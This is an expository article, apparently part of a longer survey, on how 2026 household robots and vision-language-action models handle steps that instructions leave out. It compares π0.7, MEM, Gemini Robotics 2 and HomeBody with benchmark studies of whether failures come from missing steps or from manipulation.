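Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a VLA that the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. It has about 5 billion parameters and works like this:

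1. The robot sends the model images from up to four cameras, including several seconds of recent history, and the positions of its joints.
2. A vision-language model processes these together with the instruction.
3. A smaller network called the action expert starts from random numbers and refines them in five passes into 50 movement commands, which is one second of movement on most of the robots.
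4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then produces new ones from fresh images.

The model learns mainly from recordings of robots, many of them steered by people. Training adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to achieve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\big]$$

where $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next stretch of movement in a recording, $o_{t-T:t}$ is what the robot had just observed and $C_t$ is the prompt. In other words, training makes the recorded movement more probable in the situation where it occurred.

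Suppose many of the training recordings show people steering a robot to put a plate in a microwave, and they had the robot pull the handle first only if the door was closed. A model that learns this pattern will pull the handle when the robot's cameras show a closed door, even though nobody has written down that the door must be open.

### What demonstrations add and what they hide

Like the simulator logs that Misra and colleagues used, demonstrations contain steps people wouldn't think to mention. Demonstrations also contain details that are hard to put into words. Ai and colleagues point out that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to grasp the handle.

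π0.7 can carry out many unstated steps from a short command when the task is in its training data. When the researchers told it to take out the trash, it had to open the cabinet under the sink, pull out the bin, remove the bag, fit a new one, put the bin back and close the cabinet. The command mentions none of the steps after removing the bag, but those steps counted toward the score, and π0.7 performed almost as well as a model trained specially for the task.

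The drawback is that an engineer can't read what the model has learned. Anyone reading the STRIPS description of `bake` can see that it has no condition about grease and add one. With a VLA, the engineer has to test the robot on an ungreased tray and, if it fails, usually collect more recordings. The robot also has no stored reason for pulling the handle, whereas SHRDLU could trace each action back to the goal it served.

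Recordings don't show which steps are necessary and which are merely usual. Ai and colleagues note that if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on those recordings will often ignore the instruction and do it again. They tested this by asking π0.7, which had learned to move food from a fridge to a microwave, to move it from the microwave to the fridge. It did much better than earlier models, but only with a second model that generated pictures of what the cameras should show a few seconds later. The researchers also had a person coach the robot through this task, so the result is weak evidence that π0.7 can work out on its own the order in which to open the doors.

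The model also has no pattern to follow for situations missing from its training data. If every recording of baking starts with an empty oven, those recordings won't teach a robot to check for a frying pan left inside. Companies use different material for this early training. Epoch AI lists video generation at 1X, simulations at Skild AI and recordings of real robots at Generalist AI. A model can't learn about germs or sticking biscuits from a simulation that doesn't include them.

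Physical Intelligence also trains on failed attempts. People label recordings for quality and mistakes, and at run time the prompt specifies the highest quality and no mistakes. This should help with errors that the labellers can see, such as a missed grasp. But if they don't notice that a robot sliced lettuce on a contaminated board, the recording enters the training data as a good example.

### A sweet potato and an air fryer

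The researchers tested π0.7 on an air fryer, an appliance for which they had not set out to collect recordings. In its own account, *π0.7* (2026), the company Physical Intelligence says that the robot was given a single command to load a sweet potato into the fryer. After a few false starts, it did part of the task but didn't finish. Ai and colleagues write that simply asking for a long, unfamiliar task like cooking a sweet potato "would not work", because it has several stages and can take up to five minutes.

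A person then coached the robot through the task, one command at a time. Ai and colleagues give five commands, which settled a lot of what the single command had left open:

| The coach's command | What the robot no longer had to work out |
| --- | --- |
| Grasp the fryer's handle with the left hand | Where to start, and with which hand |
| Open the fryer with the left hand | That the fryer must be open before the potato goes in |
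| Pick up the sweet potato with the right hand | Which hand to use for the potato |
| Put the sweet potato into the fryer | When to do this |
| Close the fryer | That the task doesn't end with the potato inside |

Besides planning the steps, the human coach could watch the robot and wait until the fryer was open before moving on to the next one.

Coaching worked much better than the single command, and better still with the generated pictures. The paper shows these results only in a bar chart, without exact rates or the number of trials. Ai and colleagues put success at 60–80% for unfamiliar tasks in general, or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot, and often above 90% for tasks in the training data.

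The bars show progress rather than success. The robot got one point each for opening the fryer, picking up the potato, putting it in and closing the fryer, so an attempt that left the fryer open would still score 75%. Ai and colleagues describe the task as using an air fryer to cook a sweet potato, but they give no point for setting the time or switching the fryer on, so a robot can get a perfect score without cooking the potato.

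The researchers then used the coaching to train a high-level policy, a model that replaces the coach. It takes in the camera images, the overall task and the commands given so far, and produces the next command. On five tasks, including loading the air fryer and toasting a bagel, the robot did roughly as well with this policy as with a live coach. It reached this performance without anyone steering it through the new tasks by hand.

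This is an easy way to teach a robot the missing steps, since telling it to open the fryer takes less work than writing a precondition in PDDL. But the policy was tested on the same tasks it had practised, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could order the steps for a new appliance, such as a waffle iron. The robot can also learn the coach's omissions, because a coach who will notice it pushing a potato against a closed fryer may not notice that nobody has washed the potato.

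It is also unclear how unfamiliar the air fryer was. After a long search of the training data, Physical Intelligence found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some related material in a public dataset. These looked quite different from the test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data, they can't say for certain which tasks are new.

Some short unfamiliar tasks worked without coaching, such as pressing the plunger of a French press and scooping rice into a rice cooker that was already open.

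### Who knew about the masher?

Before π0.7, Physical Intelligence had tested an earlier model, π0.6, on something closer to following a recipe, which was getting out the supplies. Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, added a memory so that the robot could keep track of tasks lasting up to 15 minutes. The model works at two levels:

```
high level:  goal + current images + notes so far  →  next subtask + updated notes
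low level:   goal + recent images + next subtask   →  movements
```

The notes are ordinary sentences, such as one saying that the robot has put a plate in the cabinet and picked up a bowl. If the robot fails to pick up the bowl, the notes are supposed to stay the same until it succeeds, which avoids SayCan's error of recording failed steps as done. Engineers can read the notes and subtasks, so this design is easier to inspect than one that produces only movements. But the notes and subtasks record what the robot chose to do, not the conditions that made it necessary.

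For mashed potatoes, the robot received an 84-word prompt about moving six things. This is where the necessary knowledge came from:

| What the robot needed to know | Source |
| --- | --- |
| The dish calls for potatoes, butter, milk and a masher | Prompt |
| The masher is in the top drawer to the left of the sink | Prompt |
| The lid has to come off the pot and go on the countertop | Prompt |
| The pot goes in the sink | Prompt |
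| The fridge and the drawer have to be open | Training |
| Somebody should close them afterwards | Training |

A person wrote the first four rows, but only some of what they contain is common sense. A robot can't work out from general knowledge which drawer holds the masher in a kitchen it has never seen, and a human guest would have to ask or search too. Needing a masher and having to remove the lid are common sense, but people still spelled out both here. Nyga and Beetz were already trying to infer unnamed tools in 2012, and Winograd gave SHRDLU a procedure for clearing the top of a block, which is similar to removing a lid.

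The model itself mostly supplied the steps involving doors and drawers, and the movements. Physical Intelligence mentions remembering to close cabinets and drawers as one of the task's challenges. But the scoring gave one point for each item put in the right place, so a robot could get full marks even if it left the fridge open.

Torne and colleagues trained the model on 42 of these recipe set-ups and tested it on five of them, with ten attempts at each. The tests used the same recipes with new kitchens and objects. Removing either the written notes or the memory of recent images made the results much worse. The researchers don't report a test with a shorter prompt, such as "get out what you need for mashed potatoes", so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the detail the model needed.

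The same model also made a grilled cheese sandwich, after extra training on that task. It earned points for assembling the sandwich in the pan, cooking each side for 30 seconds to 3 minutes, flipping it and putting it on a plate. The scoring didn't cover turning the heat on or off, or whether the bread had browned.

### Putting a general model in charge

The high-level policies for π0.6 and π0.7 learned their steps from robot recordings or coaching. A model with much broader knowledge can plan the steps instead. In Google's Gemini Robotics 2, from July 2026, a planning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2 passes each step to a VLA (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*).

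In one of Parada's examples, a person asks a humanoid robot to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf. The robot walks to a table, picks up the can, walks to the shelves and puts the can in the bin. The request leaves out the walking and the picking up, but specifies the object and exactly where it should go.

In this system, either model can supply a step that the request leaves out. If somebody asks for the masher and the drawer is closed, ER 2 might send the VLA an instruction to open the drawer, or it might send only an instruction to fetch the masher and leave the drawer to the VLA. BakeBot's builders faced the same choice with the oven door, but they could check that either the planner or the baking skill included opening it. With two trained models, engineers can only find out by testing whether either one will supply the step.

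Google's new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers part of this problem. According to Parada, it measures whether the planning model can refuse unsafe requests to the VLA, predict whether a task is possible, and request human help when uncertain. Predicting whether a task is possible is close to checking its preconditions, except that the model also has to identify them.

Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, removed the VLA. In their September system, OpenAI's Astra model directly calls skills for navigating, picking things up, putting them down and opening drawers on a Unitree G1 humanoid. Each skill returns its result, so Astra can change its next step if something fails. Like SayCan, HomeBody chooses from a list of named skills, but it doesn't use SayCan's success estimates.

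The robot first explores the kitchen and saves images, from which Astra builds a simulated copy of the room. In one demonstration, a person says they have forgotten their medicine and asks the robot to get it and throw out a bad carton. The medicine is out of sight, so the robot uses its saved images to find the right drawer. It then opens the drawer, takes out the medicine, hands it over and discards the carton.

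This request is much less detailed than the prompt for mashed potatoes. The location came from exploring the room, whereas a person had to write it for π0.6, and Astra supplied the order of the steps. Some of the common sense may also have come from the list of skills, which has separate entries for opening a drawer and for picking something out of an open drawer.

The list has no skill for closing a drawer. Astra may have learned that people close drawers after using them, but the robot can't do it until someone adds that skill. By contrast, π0.7 can follow a command to close an air fryer without a programmed skill for air fryers, but it needed a person to give the command.

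| System | What decides the next step | Where opening an unmentioned drawer would come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.7, one command | The VLA | Similar training recordings |
| π0.7, coached | A person | The coach's command |
| π0.7 after coaching | A policy trained on the coaching | Commands the coach gave earlier |
| π0.6 with memory | A policy trained on labelled recordings | Recordings in which people opened drawers |
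| Gemini Robotics 2 | ER 2 | ER 2's plan or the VLA's training |
| HomeBody | Astra | A call to the drawer-opening skill |

Nobody has run these systems on the same set of incomplete instructions, so the table compares their designs rather than their results. Huh and colleagues demonstrate HomeBody in two filmed tasks, which show that the approach can work but not how often it does.

### Burgers, eggs and breakfast

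Several companies showed robots cooking in 2026. In December, Tau Robotics released a video of a humanoid making its founder a burger. Edwards (2026) reports in *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* that the video was one continuous take, played at up to four times normal speed, and that the robot tidied up afterwards. A robot from Genesis AI cooked a tomato and egg stir-fry, cutting the tomatoes and cracking the eggs, according to gentic.news, whereas BakeBot had no skill for cracking eggs.

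These demonstrations are good evidence that robots can now make many of the movements that cooking requires, but much weaker evidence about how they handle instructions. A company could get the same burger by training a robot on recordings of hundreds of people making that burger in that kitchen, with the ingredients already laid out. Tidying up would then be part of the recorded routine, so the robot wouldn't have to work out that it was needed. A continuous take shows that the video wasn't spliced together from several attempts, but many failed takes could have come before it.

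The SeeLight S1 robot started from a vaguer request, to prepare breakfast. Shen and Du (2026) report in *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that it fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served the meal in under 8 minutes. The request left out the food, the microwave and its door. When Nyga and colleagues' program got almost the same request in 2018, it asked what the person wanted to eat. The S1 demonstration doesn't show whether the robot chose a suitable meal from what was in the kitchen or had learned one breakfast routine. The demonstration took place in a model apartment, but the first 100 of these robots have since gone into household testing.

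In a four-minute video, a Figure humanoid running the company's Helix 02 system unloads and reloads a dishwasher, lifting the door with its foot and bumping a drawer shut with its hip. Futurism's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well* attributes the foot and hip moves to training on recorded human movement, and cautions that a different, messier kitchen might be harder. A roboticist interviewed by Scientific American makes a similar point about reliability, noting that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009 but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

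None of these accounts describes a robot being given a written recipe that is new to it. A robot that makes an excellent burger on video could still put biscuit dough on an ungreased tray if the recipe doesn't mention greasing it.

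## How much of today's household robot failure comes from missing steps?

Researchers have sorted household robots' failures by cause in several simulated homes, with conflicting results. Missing steps cause most of the failures in one test, but in others the robot mainly has trouble reaching and holding on to things.

### Plans with perfect hands

In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested 18 language models on chores from VirtualHome and from BEHAVIOR, a larger collection of simulated household tasks. In the part of the test closest to following a recipe, each model receives a text description of the objects, the goal and the rules for each action, and writes a plan. A program then runs the plan, stopping if an action fails.

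The program sorts errors by kind. A step may be missing, as when the robot takes something from a box it hasn't opened, or it may be in the plan but in the wrong order. The action may be impossible for that object, or the plan may name something that doesn't exist. The program also records extra steps, such as opening a box twice. These are the results for four of the models on 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, which take about 15 actions on average:

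| Model | Plans that could run | Missing step | Wrong order | Impossible action | Invented object or action | Extra step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 42% | 38% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 36% | 9% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69% | 25% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| o1-preview | 91% | 6% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Missing steps account for two thirds to four fifths of the plans that couldn't run. Extra steps evidently didn't stop a plan, since the other columns add up to about 100% without them. o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, missed far fewer steps than GPT-4o on these tasks, but it was only slightly better on VirtualHome, at 12% against 15%.

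Some omissions were in the goal instead of the plan. When Li and colleagues had models translate "serve a meal" into a formal goal, every model's goal had the chicken on the table but not on a plate. They attribute this to the everyday phrase "put the chicken on the table", which leaves the plate implied. A robot with that goal could carry out its plan perfectly and still put the chicken directly on the table.

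All these models are old, and nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for the models of 2026. *ReCAPA* (2026) reports that its system reached the goal in 77% of the BEHAVIOR tasks and that 84% of its plans could run. It calls this better than o1-preview, although Li and colleagues measured 81% and 91% for that model. *Structured Self-Consistency* (2026) raised success rates on VirtualHome from 14% to 33% for one model and from 32% to 36% for another. None of these figures shows how many of the remaining failures were missing steps.

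Newer models still write steps that can't run. *EGO2WORLD* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) turned annotated videos of real cooking into simulated kitchens in which every action has preconditions and effects. The planner sees only the part of the kitchen where it is standing, and when an action fails, the program reports the first precondition that didn't hold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72% for the validity of its steps, GPT-5.5 57% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50%.

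An invalid step there can also come from an error in the model's memory, such as the wrong location for a cup, rather than from missing knowledge. Cheng and colleagues gave some versions of their planner a lasting memory of the kitchen, which cut the number of times it looked around from 3,028 to 1,496. They say in their abstract that memory improved task completion, but the version that looked around without a memory completed slightly more tasks (77% against 72%). The comparison covered only 47 goals, so the difference could easily be chance.

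### Nine goals in one instruction

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used much longer tasks in *When Robots Do the Chores*. Their benchmark, LongAct, has 300 sets of chores in simulated multi-room houses. An instruction might call for a laptop and a mug of pens on the bedroom desk, a cup of coffee, and the lamp switched on. Each set has nine goals on average, and a person needs more than 500 steps of walking, turning and handling things to finish it.

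The HoloMind agent uses a vision-language model in several roles. One planner splits the instruction into goals and identifies which depend on others, and a second writes the detailed steps for each goal. An executor turns the steps into simulator commands. The agent keeps a map of the objects it has seen, and a critic checks for errors and can trigger a new plan.

With GPT-5, HoloMind met 59% of the goals but completed every goal in only 16% of the sets. People controlling the same robot with a keyboard and mouse met 93% of the goals and completed 67% of the sets. The agent's structure made a large difference for Qwen3-VL-32B, a smaller model, which met 6% of the goals on its own and 51% inside HoloMind.

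Zhu and colleagues then had a language model sort 301 failed checklist items by cause:

| Cause | Share | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carrying out actions | 46.3% | 139 |
| Planning | 27.7% | 83 |
| Perception and memory | 26.0% | 78 |

In most of the memory failures, the agent had already seen the object but failed to retrieve it or confused it with another. Jiang and colleagues found much the same with GPT-5 mini in a text-based home. Only 4% of all failed items were labeled "absent", which apparently means the agent never found the object.

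Manipulation seems to be a bigger problem than planning in this table, but some of the 139 items could be missing steps that were classified as something else. Zhu and colleagues say that manipulation was the hardest part of carrying out actions. Their robot handles things by giving one of seven commands, including "Pick", "Open" and "Slice", which the simulator then carries out. An "execution" error therefore means that the robot stopped in the wrong place or gave the wrong command. In one published example, it can't slice bread because the bread isn't on a surface. That is an unmet precondition, and the missing step is to put the bread down, but the problem came up while the robot was carrying out its plan.

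Another experiment in the same paper suggests that poor planning causes more failures than poor execution. With a weak model in every role, the agent met 24.5% of the goals. Zhu and colleagues then tried a stronger model in one role at a time. Upgrading the planner that writes the detailed steps raised the result to 42.8%, while upgrading the executor raised it only to 27.1%. This is better evidence about causes than labels assigned from a log because it measures the effect of improving one part, though the result might differ for an agent that started with a strong model. Zhu and colleagues also report that performance dropped substantially when they gave the agent shorter instructions, closer to what a person would say.

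### When the arm stops short

*From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) tested six language models on controlling a simulated robot arm that can miss what it reaches for. The tasks came from LIBERO-10, a standard set of ten tabletop tasks. The model received two small camera images and the arm's position, and replied with a new position and whether the gripper should be open or closed. It had no training on the tasks and no ready-made skill for picking things up. Each model made 100 attempts at each of three reasoning settings, for 1,800 attempts in all.

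| Model, at its best setting | Success | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | $7.09 | $16 |
| Gemini-4 Argon | 43% | $7.84 | $18 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33% | $1.64 | $5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 33% | $1.80 | $5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12% | $3.09 | $26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | up to $0.29 | |

Across all settings, 22% of the attempts succeeded. The models put two groceries in a basket in 50–58% of attempts, depending on the groceries, but never put two mugs on the correct plates in 180 attempts. The mug instruction names both mugs and both plates and leaves out little beyond picking the mugs up, so a forgotten step is unlikely to explain the failures.

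How the attempts ended gives a rough idea of the causes. Of the 1,400 failures, 681 ended when the model gave up, often after repeated failed grasps or after knocking something out of reach. Another 432 hit a limit on steps, calls or cost. In the remaining 287, about a fifth, the model reported that it had finished when it hadn't. This last group could include models that left out the final step as well as models that misread the scene. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, stopped with tomato sauce and ketchup in the basket while the soup it should have fetched was still on the table.

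Some failures occurred because the arm moved less far than the model specified. Between one decision and the next, it covered on average only 64–72% of the specified distance, and 21–36% of the movements covered less than half. A model could choose the right step and the right place, and the gripper could still miss the object. Part of the failure rate therefore comes from the software between the model and the arm, and provides little evidence about whether models can plan chores.

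### A hundred tasks with demonstrations

The BEHAVIOR challenge is a yearly competition in which a simulated two-armed robot must drive around a house and do whole chores, such as making microwave popcorn. Teams get 200 human demonstrations of each task. The score, called Q, gives partial credit for each goal condition met at the end.

| | 2025 winner | 2026 winner | 2026 runner-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
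| Tasks | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Q | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Tasks fully completed | 12% | 48% | 41% |

The robots improved this much even though the organisers cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up, which uses a model that predicts future video together with the robot's movements. The runner-up made popcorn in 29 of 30 attempts in the team's own tests but never managed to clean a trumpet.

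He and colleagues also picked the best result for each starting situation from all their past runs. Of these selected runs, 80% succeeded, compared with 41% when the system ran normally. So in about two thirds of the situations where the system would usually fail, some version of it had completed the whole chore at least once. Picking the best of many runs favors lucky ones, but a robot that never knew a necessary step would be unlikely to do it by luck, so most of these failures look like unreliability rather than missing steps.

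Losing track of the task was a relatively small problem. A closed microwave can look the same before and after cooking, so the runner-up's system estimates how far through the task the robot is. In one comparison, replacing a simple clock with a learned estimate raised the rate of full success only from 25% to 27%.

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), who placed ninth, report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that "a single failed grasp ends many episodes", because the demonstrations contain almost no recoveries. They also had GPT-6 Astra control the robot in 14 tasks that their trained model did badly on. Astra first practised each task, with access to human demonstrations, and scored an average Q of 0.64, against 0.11 for the trained model. The team chose these tasks partly because Astra did better on them, so the gap overstates its general advantage.

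In the team's experience, better tools for Astra mattered more than the wording of its prompts. When the software estimated positions from ordinary camera images, the gripper missed objects by centimetres, and switching to depth images fixed this. Long drives made the robot fall over until the team limited its speed. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes a similar system, in which Astra prepares its own notes before a test. Its notes for BEHAVIOR mostly cover how to grasp particular objects, where tools should touch them, and how to check for and recover from errors. According to He and colleagues, the system completed 37% of the 100 tasks, attempting each once.

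All this points to problems with manipulation, but the challenge was unlikely to reveal many missing steps because the demonstrations already include steps such as opening the microwave. Larchenko and colleagues' trained model also receives only a code for the task, not a written instruction.

### Why the counts disagree

Each test can find only the failures that its set-up allows. Li and colleagues gave their models a complete description of the room and assumed that every action would be carried out perfectly, so almost nothing but the planning could go wrong. The BEHAVIOR teams had the steps in their training data and had to make a robot carry them out. A robot reading an unfamiliar recipe in an unfamiliar kitchen has to work out the missing steps and also carry them out, and neither test required both. Physical Intelligence's air fryer test of π0.7 came closer to that situation, and the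 same arms did much better once a person supplied the steps.

The causes also overlap. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, found that a robot in BEHAVIOR could complete one skill correctly but be unable to start the next. If the robot picks up a radio with its fingers over the power button, one researcher might call that a bad grasp, and another might say the plan lacks a step for turning the radio round.

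Even when the causes are clear, small errors in movement add up over a long task. If a task takes 25 actions and each succeeds independently 99% of the time, the robot completes the task in

$$0.99^{25} \approx 0.78$$

or 78% of attempts. At 95% per action, it completes only 28%.

Early failures can also hide a missing step. Suppose the robot's plan leaves out something that action 20 depends on, so that no attempt can succeed. If each action works 95% of the time, the robot gets through the first 19 in only 38% of attempts. Someone who recorded only the first failure in each attempt would blame manipulation for the other 62%, although those attempts would still have failed at action 20 if manipulation had been perfect. A program that checked the same plan as text would find the missing step every time.

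How much each problem matters depends on how good the robot already is at the other. Suppose that 80% of plans contain every necessary step, again for a task of 25 actions:

| Success per action | Tasks completed | With perfect plans | With perfect hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| 99% | 62% | 78% | 80% |

For the clumsier robot, perfect plans would add only 6 points, while perfect physical execution would add 58. For the better robot, the gains would be 16 and 18. If robots keep improving as fast as they did between the last two BEHAVIOR challenges, missing steps will probably cause a growing share of the remaining failures. Latent failures of the kind *SIMMER* counts would add to the total, because these tests don't detect them.
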